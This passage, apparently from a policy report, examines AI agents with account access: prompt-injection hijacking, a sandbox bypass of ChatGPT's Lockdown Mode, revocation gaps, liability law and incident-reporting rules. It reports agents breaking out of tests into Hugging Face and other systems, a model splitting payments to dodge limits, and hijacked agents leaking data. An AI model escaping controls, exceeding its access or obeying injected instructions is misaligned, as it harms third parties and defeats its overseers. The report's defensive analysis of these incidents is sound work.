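Some vendors also let users switch off the features that make hijacking worthwhile. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting for people with very sensitive information. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, it restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables live browsing, Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads. Hostile text may still reach the model, but the model has fewer ways to send anything out. In exchange, users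 lose many capabilities and are left with something much closer to the ChatGPT of 2022.

In November 2026, Check Point Research published a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview web pages inside a conversation, and it ran these previews in a sandbox. A flaw in the sandbox let a preview open a window that the restrictions didn't cover, so private data could still get out. In some circumstances the window could open without a click. The researchers said the same flaw might help with phishing or delivering malware. Duggan (2026) reports in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* that OpenAI had already fixed the flaw on 18 September and that users had nothing to install.

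The flaw was in the program that displays the model's answers, so better training of the model wouldn't have closed it. Lockdown Mode may still help, since an attacker needed an unusual flaw to do what might otherwise have taken one web request. But a setting meant to stop data from leaving can block only the routes its makers have identified, and this was the second route that Check Point had found in ChatGPT in about two months.

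### Logs, the stop button and what survives revocation

Every safeguard described so far can fail, and the damage then depends on how quickly somebody notices. Dots have an Activity view that lists their current and past actions, and Xcelcor suggests reading it once a week. A weekly check would catch an unwanted subscription but would be too late to stop a bank transfer.

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker recorded the chain of people and agents behind each action in a log designed to show tampering. That would help an investigator tell whether a hijacked agent or a dishonest bookkeeper was responsible, which is often impossible from a bank's own log. Someone also has to act on what a log shows. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the staff on call let the test continue.

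A dot's owner can stop the agent by choosing "Pause" from its profile menu. For companies that run many agents, OpenAI announced Control Room on its *Safety* news page on 9 November, describing it as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads".

Stopping an agent at the right moment is harder, because it may be partway through a task, with 17 of 40 payments made, for example. Some of the sandboxes in Rashidi's review group an agent's actions so that the software can undo them together, and one had a reported success rate of 100% in its developers' own tests. This works for files on a computer the owner controls, but it can't bring back an email that has reached a stranger or money that has reached another bank. A stop command also has to reach sub-agents and queued jobs, which may carry on after the main agent has stopped.

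Revocation, or cancelling a credential, is slower and less complete than people expect. OpenAI says that after a user changes a stolen ChatGPT password, current sessions end "within 30 minutes", which can leave a thief enough time to copy a lot of data.

Revoking a credential also doesn't always end the access it gave. Services record each session, token and key separately, so cancelling one may leave the others working. Whoever held the credential may also have used it to create things such as another API key, a mail-forwarding rule or an extra user. Salesloft's attackers, for example, added a guest user to its GitHub account. Such a user has its own credential, so cancelling the stolen one doesn't remove it. The owner has to find and delete everything the thief or agent created, which is nearly impossible without good logs.

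Sometimes an agent is designed to keep its access after one party withdraws authorisation. In VERA, a system described by Zhou and Zhang, two departments might both authorise the same agent. If one withdraws, the agent keeps working for the other. That is sensible for a shared tool, but an administrator would be wrong to think that one withdrawal had switched the agent off.

An agent may also keep memories from an account after losing access to it. According to Xcelcor, dot owners currently can't view or delete individual memories, so disconnecting a mailbox won't remove an instruction that an attacker planted through it.

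### Should companies treat models as insiders?

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

Companies already know how to limit a treasurer's authority, require a second signature and keep records without first deciding whether the treasurer is honest. They could apply the same rules to an agent without settling whether it is malicious, confused or hijacked. OpenAI says it already does some of this with the persistent agents it runs internally, which have their own identities, sandboxes, automatic review and monitoring.

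Shajari explains why the comparison between agents and employees is limited. Some controls on employees transfer to software. A second signature can become an independent approval, and a written procedure can become a rule that a program enforces. But companies also rely on employees' professional duties, their careers and their fear of punishment. An accountant with permission to empty an account will usually see that doing so would be wrong, and she would lose her job for it. An agent has no job to lose, and a company can't count on it to hold back when its permissions are too broad.

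Agents also fail in ways that employees rarely do. A stranger might take control of an agent with one email, and the same trick may work on thousands of agents at other firms that afternoon. So companies that adopt Nadella's proposal probably need tighter limits for an agent than for a person in the same job, even if the agent is better at the work.

### An invoice assistant with less access

A shop owner might use an AI assistant to read suppliers' invoices, enter them in the books, pay them and answer suppliers' questions. At first, she gives it access to her own accounts because this takes five minutes. She could then cut its access to the minimum it needs.

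| Job | Broad access | Minimum access | What this prevents | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | Her whole mailbox | A separate mailbox for invoices, which no other account uses for password resets | Reading her private mail or taking over her other accounts | Suppliers must use a new address, or she forwards their mail |
| Entering them in the accounts | Her own login | The assistant's own login, which can only create draft bills | Deleting records or changing a supplier's bank details | She approves each bill and adds new suppliers herself |
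| Paying | A browser signed in to her bank | No bank access, only a list of payments for her to make | Any payment without her | Payments wait until she has time |
| Answering suppliers | Permission to email anyone | A broker that sends plain-text replies to addresses on her supplier list | Sending her records to a stranger | She answers new suppliers and sends attachments herself |
| Between jobs | Tokens that work for months | Tokens that the broker cancels after each batch | Use of an old stolen token | Very little, once somebody has set it up |

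Some small tools already work this way. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a mail connector whose developer removed risky functions instead of guarding them. The connector also blocks some recipients based on where it encountered their addresses.

If a hostile email now hijacks the assistant, the assistant can create a false draft bill or tell one supplier what another charges. It can't pay anybody, and it can write to the attacker only if the attacker is a supplier or has broken into a supplier's mailbox. Someone who steals a token can read the invoices until the current batch is finished, which still exposes business information. An overreaching assistant can fill the accounts with wrong drafts, which is annoying but reversible.

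A dishonest employee who runs the assistant can submit a false bill but still needs the owner to pay it. If the owner wants to cheat her suppliers, none of these limits will stop her, because she set them and can remove them.

The harm most likely to remain is an old one, the fake invoice. The assistant enters a convincing bill that seems to come from a real supplier, and the owner pays it along with thirty others. Her approval is the last check, and she will probably read less carefully as months pass without a problem. A simple program can help by comparing the account number on each bill with the supplier's record and showing her only the bills that don't match. The program checks every bill the same way and leaves her perhaps one a week to review.

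If she finds having no automatic payments too inconvenient, the broker could pay known suppliers at their recorded account numbers, up to $500 per payment and $2,000 a week. Without the weekly limit, an agent could split a large sum into small transfers, as a model did in the simulated bank. As long as the broker is secure, she can lose at most $2,000 a week without approving anything. The money can only go to businesses she already deals with, so she might well get it back by phoning them.

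## Who is responsible for what an agent does through someone's account?

A customer asks her agent to order a $30 water filter for her coffee machine. The agent is signed in to her account at an online shop, and it buys a new coffee machine for $640 with the card she saved there. She finds out from the confirmation email, too late to cancel, and wants her money back.

The shop received the same order whether the agent misread the product page, the customer told it only to "sort out the coffee machine", a seller on the shop's marketplace hid an instruction in a listing, or the customer wanted the machine on Tuesday and regretted it by Friday.

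The account holder says she never agreed to the purchase. The company that provides the agent can reply that she connected the account, chose how freely the agent could act, and accepted terms that warned of mistakes. The shop shipped an order placed by a signed-in customer, and it may add that its terms ban agents. Her bank paid a charge made with valid card details and will ask whether she let somebody use them. If a seller planted the instruction that led the agent to buy, the seller has probably committed fraud and owes her the money, but to recover it she would have to discover the trick and find the seller.

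Two legal questions are easy to confuse: whether her permission lets an agent into a shop that forbids agents, and who bears the loss when an agent with permission does something she didn't want. A court can decide the first without deciding who bears the $640 loss.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity is about the first question, under US law. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to shop, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to label the Assistant's visits as coming from an agent,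 a label that would have let Amazon block them.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a useful precedent for Amazon from 2016, when an appeals court held that Facebook could shut out the company Power Ventures even though users had willingly shared their logins with it. In March 2026, a federal judge in California sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity entered those accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. A commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), cites an earlier description of that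 ruling as "a shockingly poor effort".

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, overturned the order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depends on the word "accesses". The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the Supreme Court has interpreted access as entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots but never connect to Amazon's servers; the browser on the customer's computer does. The Assistant can't be the "whoever" either, because it is a tool, not a person. The customer is therefore the one who enters Amazon's store, with the Assistant's help.

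The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law. Courts resolve real ambiguities in such laws against liability, and Amazon's interpretation might have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime. In Power Ventures, the court had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers.

Because the judges ruled only on "access", they did not decide whether a customer's permission outweighs a shop's refusal. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its user terms of service. A shop that bans agents could therefore close the customer's account. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the decision as giving AI developers some protection, which seems right as long as their products work like Comet.

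Many agents, including OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse, work on computers in their makers' clouds, so the company's machine connects to the shop. Judge Smith expressly did not decide whether, on different facts, a company might control an agent in a way that counts as entering, so a lawsuit over a cloud agent could come out differently. Amazon has already refused Muse access to its website.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit again left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerns only a temporary order, and the August decision sent the case back to the lower court. Courts in other countries need not follow the ruling. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, whether access is authorised depends on consent from someone entitled to control it, so a British court might give more weight to the shop's refusal.

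### Who pays for the coffee machine?

The customer does not necessarily have to pay just because she is the one who "accessed" the shop. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting a hacking law, and it explicitly left open other matters, including claims for negligence and similar wrongs.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung report in *AI Identity* (2026) that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Someone can still be liable, but courts have to apply older rules about contracts, carelessness and stolen cards, which can lead to different results.

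The shop has a good argument under contract law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, software can make a binding contract for its user even if no person reviewed its actions. The Act sometimes lets people cancel a mistaken purchase if the shop's automated system gave them no chance to correct it. But most online shops show a confirmation page, and it is unclear whether the agent's mistake counts as the customer's own.

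Singapore's Court of Appeal was similarly strict in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, automated programs traded coins at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority held that the exchange had no right to reverse them. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the trading program.

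A customer in the UK or the EU may be able to undo an agent's purchase without settling who was responsible for it. She can generally cancel an online purchase of ordinary goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though she may have to pay for the return. The US has no equivalent federal right for online shopping, so a customer there depends on the shop's returns policy. Neither the right to cancel nor a returns policy helps much if the agent has bought a non-refundable flight or sent money to a stranger.

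The customer might instead claim against the agent's provider. Agency law covers people who act for others. If a human assistant overspends, the employer may still owe the shop, but can try to recover the money from the assistant. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense and the customer can't sue it. She could argue that the provider had agreed to shop for her and owed her an agent's duties, but the provider will probably have rejected that description in its terms.

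Those terms may also limit what she can recover. In December 2024, OpenAI's US consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Under such a cap, a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of her $640. In the UK, by contrast, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and consumer terms can't exclude that duty.

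A negligence claim would require her to show that the provider's carelessness caused her loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that chatbot misled Air Canada's own customer on the airline's own website. An agent that makes a mistake in another company's shop is a harder case, particularly if its maker had warned of mistakes and offered an approval setting that the customer switched off. Many US states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially where a contract already covers the matter.

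The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim compensation for damage caused by a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. Covered damage includes injury, harm to property and the loss of private data, so a person could have a claim if an agent deletes their family photos. They probably couldn't claim if it buys a coffee machine they didn't want, because they have only lost money.

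### When is a payment unauthorised?

The customer's quickest way to recover her money is usually through her bank. If a payment was unauthorised, the law in many countries limits her loss, even if the shop or the provider is unwilling to help.

| Payment | Law | Most she normally loses if it was unauthorised | What an agent makes unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Electronic Fund Transfer Act | $50 if she reports a stolen card or login within two business days, more if she waits | Whether she gave access to whoever made the payment |
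| US credit card | Truth in Lending Act | $50 | Whether the agent appeared to have her authority |
| UK card | Payment Services Regulations 2017 | £35, or everything if she was grossly negligent | Whether she consented to this payment |
| EU card | Second Payment Services Directive | €50, or everything if she was grossly negligent | The same |

Congress wrote the US definitions of an unauthorised payment in the 1970s, with thieves and borrowed cards in mind. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. For debit cards, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person could no longer use it. A parent who lends a teenager a debit card and the PIN usually can't recover what the teenager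 overspends.

This scheme is hard to apply to an agent. If the agent counts as the customer's tool and misreads her request, the bank can say she made the payment herself. If a seller's hidden text caused the purchase, she can say the seller is the "person" who made it, and that she never gave the seller access to her account. So she might be entitled to a refund if the agent was hijacked but not if it made a mistake, although the payment looks the same to the bank. To get the refund, she would also have to return the coffee machine, since keeping it would count as a benefit.

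UK and EU law makes the account holder's consent central, which seems to help her unless telling the agent to buy whatever it thought best counts as consent in advance. US banks also have little official help with such cases, because federal banking agencies have spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

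### What the card networks ask for

Most card disputes never reach a court. The bank reverses the payment under the card network's rules, and the shop either accepts the loss or contests it. For ordinary online purchases, the shop usually bears the cost of fraud. If the cardholder confirmed the payment through 3-D Secure, an extra check such as a code or a prompt in the bank's app, the bank generally bears the cost instead.

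The card networks have added ways to identify agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires an agent to be registered and verified before it can pay. The agent then pays with a token tied to it instead of the card number, and the customer sets limits on what it may buy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, lets an approved agent cryptographically sign its requests to a shop. The shop checks the signature against a public key to confirm that the visitor is a known agent acting for a customer. Each signature works only at one shop and expires quickly, so a thief can't save it for later.

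Unlike a saved card, these arrangements identify the agent. They do much less to show that the agent bought what the customer asked for, since a registered agent with a valid token and a $700 limit could still buy the coffee machine.

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, comes closer to recording her wishes. If the customer is present, she signs the exact contents of the basket. If she is away, she signs limits in advance, such as "a water filter, up to $40", which are sent with the order. The shop could then reject the coffee machine, or the bank could see afterwards that it was outside the limits. If the limits were vague, they would not settle the dispute.

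None of this applies when an agent signs in to a shop as the customer and pays with the card stored there, as in the example. The card network then processes the payment as an ordinary purchase. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet would leave better evidence, because it checks with the owner about each payment.

### What the records leave out

To find out what happened, an investigator would have to trace the order from the shop back to the customer's instruction. Otsuka and colleagues examine the identity standards that could record these steps. Most of the useful links are missing or remain with one company.

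- **The instruction.** The provider has the conversation in which the customer asked for a filter. The shop and the bank don't.
- **The agent's setup.** Its standing instructions, tools and permissions can all change while its name and login stay the same. Unless the provider kept a copy from that day, nobody can be sure which version bought the machine.
- **Any helpers.** If the main agent passed the shopping to a sub-agent, OAuth would cover a single handover well enough. There is no deployed standard for checking a longer chain of delegation back to the customer.
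- **The program that sent the order.** A system called SPIFFE can prove which running program made a request. It can't show why, or what the program will do next.
- **The order itself.** The shop's log shows her account, her session and her card.

Running the agent again may not reproduce a mistake, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. It may misread the page and buy the wrong filter once, then buy the right one in each of ten reruns.

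Companies often have the same problem with their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If five agents and two employees use one key, the log can't show which of them deleted a file. Separate accounts would show that, but not who gave the instruction.

In the US, the UK and the EU, the bank generally has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised. Under UK and EU law, a record of the card's use is not necessarily enough to prove this. These rules protect honest customers when the log records only that their account was used. They also help a dishonest customer who blames the agent for a purchase she regrets, because the bank has little evidence to check her claim against.

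The agent's provider could often settle the matter, but it may be the company the user wants to sue. In the UK and the EU, data protection law gives her a right to ask for her personal data, which should include her conversation with the agent and may include the agent's record of actions. She would have to ask before the provider deletes the data.

### The Arizona investigation

On 18 November 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes her remarks at a press conference in Chicago. Mayes said her office was investigating whether there were ongoing violations of Arizona law. She would not name the other companies or the banks her office had contacted,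 or say how the banks had responded.

Mayes announced an investigation but no charges, and she called the infiltration "apparent". Her remarks don't establish that any agent broke into an Arizona bank, or that OpenAI was responsible. The investigation is separate from the lawsuit described in the Arizona Attorney General's Office release *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, which is about the safety of ChatGPT. California's attorney general sued OpenAI two days before Mayes spoke, alleging that it developed a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures. That is also an allegation, although OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face.

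*US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that banks had already noticed agents in their customers' accounts. According to Claims Journal, major US banks have been blocking outside agents from working in those accounts and making transactions. "Unvetted" only means that the bank hasn't checked the agent. If a customer gives her agent her banking login, the agent is still unvetted, and on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning she may be the one who entered the account. But no customer has authorized an agent that leaves a test environment and uses a password it found, as OpenAI's did in July.

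Mayes's published remarks don't make clear which of these she suspects. If nobody sent the agents, prosecutors will probably have to look at the people who built and ran them, since most crimes require someone to have acted knowingly or at least recklessly. What a company's staff knew about its agents' earlier behaviour, and how they responded to the first alerts, could then matter more than the banks' logs.

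## What have governments and standards bodies asked for?

Suppose a small accounting firm buys an agent in March to draft letters. In June, someone at the firm connects it to the payroll system and the firm's bank. The agent can now do far more damage, although the model is the same and the company that trained it may not know about the new connections.

Many AI rules depend on facts settled before an AI system is given account credentials. The EU's AI Act (2024) puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) use a threshold of 10²⁶. The AI Act also lists high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit but not paying invoices. Whether a product counts as high-risk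 depends mainly on what its provider intends it for.

A complaint under California's law, SB 53, also concerned what a model could do. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI says the group misread the framework. The reported dispute did not involve the accounts that customers might connect to the model.

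Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, providers should consider a model's access to tools when they assess its risks. A provider can therefore plan in general for customers who connect bank accounts, but it can't assess what this particular firm did in June.

### What the official guidance says about credentials

Security and standards agencies have paid much more attention to access. The most detailed advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization the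 following month.

| Document | Who it addresses | What it asks about credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from six agencies | Organisations that build, sell or run agents, especially in government and critical infrastructure | A separate identity and keys for each agent, minimum permissions, and credentials that expire when the job ends |
| NIST concept paper | Companies and software makers interested in agent identity | How to adapt standards such as OAuth, limit permissions and trace a chain of delegation |
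| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents, whether they built or bought them | Minimum access to tools and data, an identity for each agent, and no more permissions than the person it acts for |

None of these documents binds a private company, so nobody will fine the accounting firm for ignoring them. But governments can write the advice into their contracts, and a court might consult it when deciding whether a company was careless.

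The six agencies come closest to stating the mismatch outright, writing that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". They want systems to check permissions at every request instead of once at start-up, and to stop agents from changing their own privileges. In one of their examples, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install software updates. A dishonest employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the employee isn't allowed to delete them. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them.

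They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Most people would consider a mailbox sensitive, so this advice is hard to reconcile with the agents that companies now sell. The guidance is also little help to the owner of a personal agent, who can't give the agent its own cryptographic keys if her email provider doesn't offer that option.

In the first half of 2026, NIST mostly asked questions. Captain Compliance, a privacy software company, lists comment deadlines of 9 March for agent security and 2 April for identity and authorization. NIST also planned meetings with particular industries from April, and promised guidelines and reference designs. According to a summary by Plushcap, NIST's concept paper favours adapting existing identity standards over inventing new ones. It also calls for least privilege and audit trails, and notes that permission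 is hard to track when one agent delegates to another, a problem Otsuka and colleagues also found.

Singapore's framework fits the accounting firm best because it starts with how a particular agent is used. Under it, an organisation should consider what data and systems the agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether somebody can reverse its actions. By those criteria, the firm should have made a new assessment in June. The framework is voluntary, but it states that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

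### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is binding. It distinguishes providers, which develop a model or system and put it on the market, from deployers, which use a system professionally.

Under the EU AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the compliance firm Nemko Digital. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the computers it runs on. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that providers must address. The duty to secure the model mainly protects the model itself from theft and sabotage, so it does little to protect a customer's mailbox.

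These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who uses an agent for her own shopping is not a deployer. The accounting firm is a deployer, but it has few duties under the Act as long as the agent only writes letters and pays bills.

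That changes if the firm also connects the inbox for job applications and has the agent rank the candidates. This is a high-risk use, and the firm might legally become the system's provider because it changed the system's purpose. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. None of this applies yet. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is still collecting comments on a template for the rights assessment.

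Under the AI Act, connecting the agent to a folder of CVs can matter far more than connecting it to the bank, which makes almost no difference.

Some transparency rules already cover agents. Since August, interactive AI systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, so an agent that negotiates with a plumber should normally say that it is AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains who enforces this. The Commission's AI Office would oversee a dot, because OpenAI makes both the agent and the model, while a national authority would usually oversee a start-up's agent built on OpenAI's model.

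### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission's first big test of these powers concerns the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests. It first used the powers in August, when it asked leading developers about their security practices, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that it asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Commission judged them insufficient and demanded more. Uuk says its later questions covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

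On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

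The companies have a serious argument that the Act doesn't apply. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system reaches the market. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped during development. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, similarly describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

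A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison doesn't settle what the exclusion means, though it is appealing. The same article says that testing in "real world conditions" is not excluded. That provision doesn't clearly help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI never intended its agents to attack Hugging Face.

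The Commission has a better argument if it focuses on what the companies did before the tests. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument doesn't require an escaped agent to be a product on the market, though a court would still have to reconcile it with the exclusion. A company would also find the exclusion harder to invoke if it was testing a model it already sold.

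### Which event must a company report?

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from January 2027. The shorter deadline matters only if an event meets the definition, which is nearly the same in both laws. It covers four situations:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
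- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means an incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for instance through an unsupervised cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

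In one example, a stranger hijacks a personal agent by email, and the agent sends the stranger its owner's tax return and $2,000. In a second, an agent under test breaks into another company and copies private data, but nobody is hurt.

| Event | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked personal agent | No report | Probably no report for one theft of this size, though the leak of private data makes it arguable |
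| Agent that enters another company's systems | A report only if the agent also deceived its developer and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | A report if the breach is serious, unless the research exclusion applies |

A theft of $2,000 is far below the states' financial threshold of about $1 billion. The break-in does not qualify either, unless the damage is enormous or the developer concludes that the agent deceived it.

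The Hugging Face case shows how difficult that conclusion can be. The agents certainly got round OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. The exception for tests is no clearer, since OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The company would also have to decide whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If it decided that all the conditions were met on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face's credentials in the agents' files, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August. (New York's law was not yet in force.)

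Both deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its break-ins, and neither deadline would have made it check sooner. The reports also go to a state office, not to the company whose systems the agent entered. California separately requires developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which file theft rarely does.

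The EU's reporting duty is broader on paper. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules haven't ensured prompt reports so far. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a software package service. OpenAI did file a report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

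### Australia's response

The Medicare case would probably not have met the American definitions either, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was small. OpenAI's twelve-week delay in telling the government became a large part of the political dispute.

Australia's government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, but did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for "agentic cyber incidents". This would cover the break-in in the table, and might cover the hijacking. The recommendation is weaker than some headlines, such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), because the government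 could consider mandatory reporting and then decide against it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further than that recommendation by announcing a regulator to enforce standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans "significant penalties". New laws could start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

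The review also recommended options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty of failing to stop an employee's bribe unless it had adequate procedures. A similar offence for AI would avoid a problem Arizona's prosecutors may face, which is that nobody at the company meant the agent to break in. Much would depend on what counts as adequate, and lawyers could argue for years about whether OpenAI's isolation and monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in met that standard.

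### Are new rules on access necessary?

In Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), the EU's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the AI Act already covers agents because it is technology-neutral. EU data protection law covers them too, since it requires a business to use no more personal data than it needs and to secure what it has. If the accounting firm gives an agent its whole client database to send one letter, it may already be breaking that law. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of many connected products to give a first warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw. It may cover an agent that comes as an app, though lawyers could dispute whether a successful prompt injection reveals a "flaw".

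American authorities are also using older laws. Bot Mutiny notes that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

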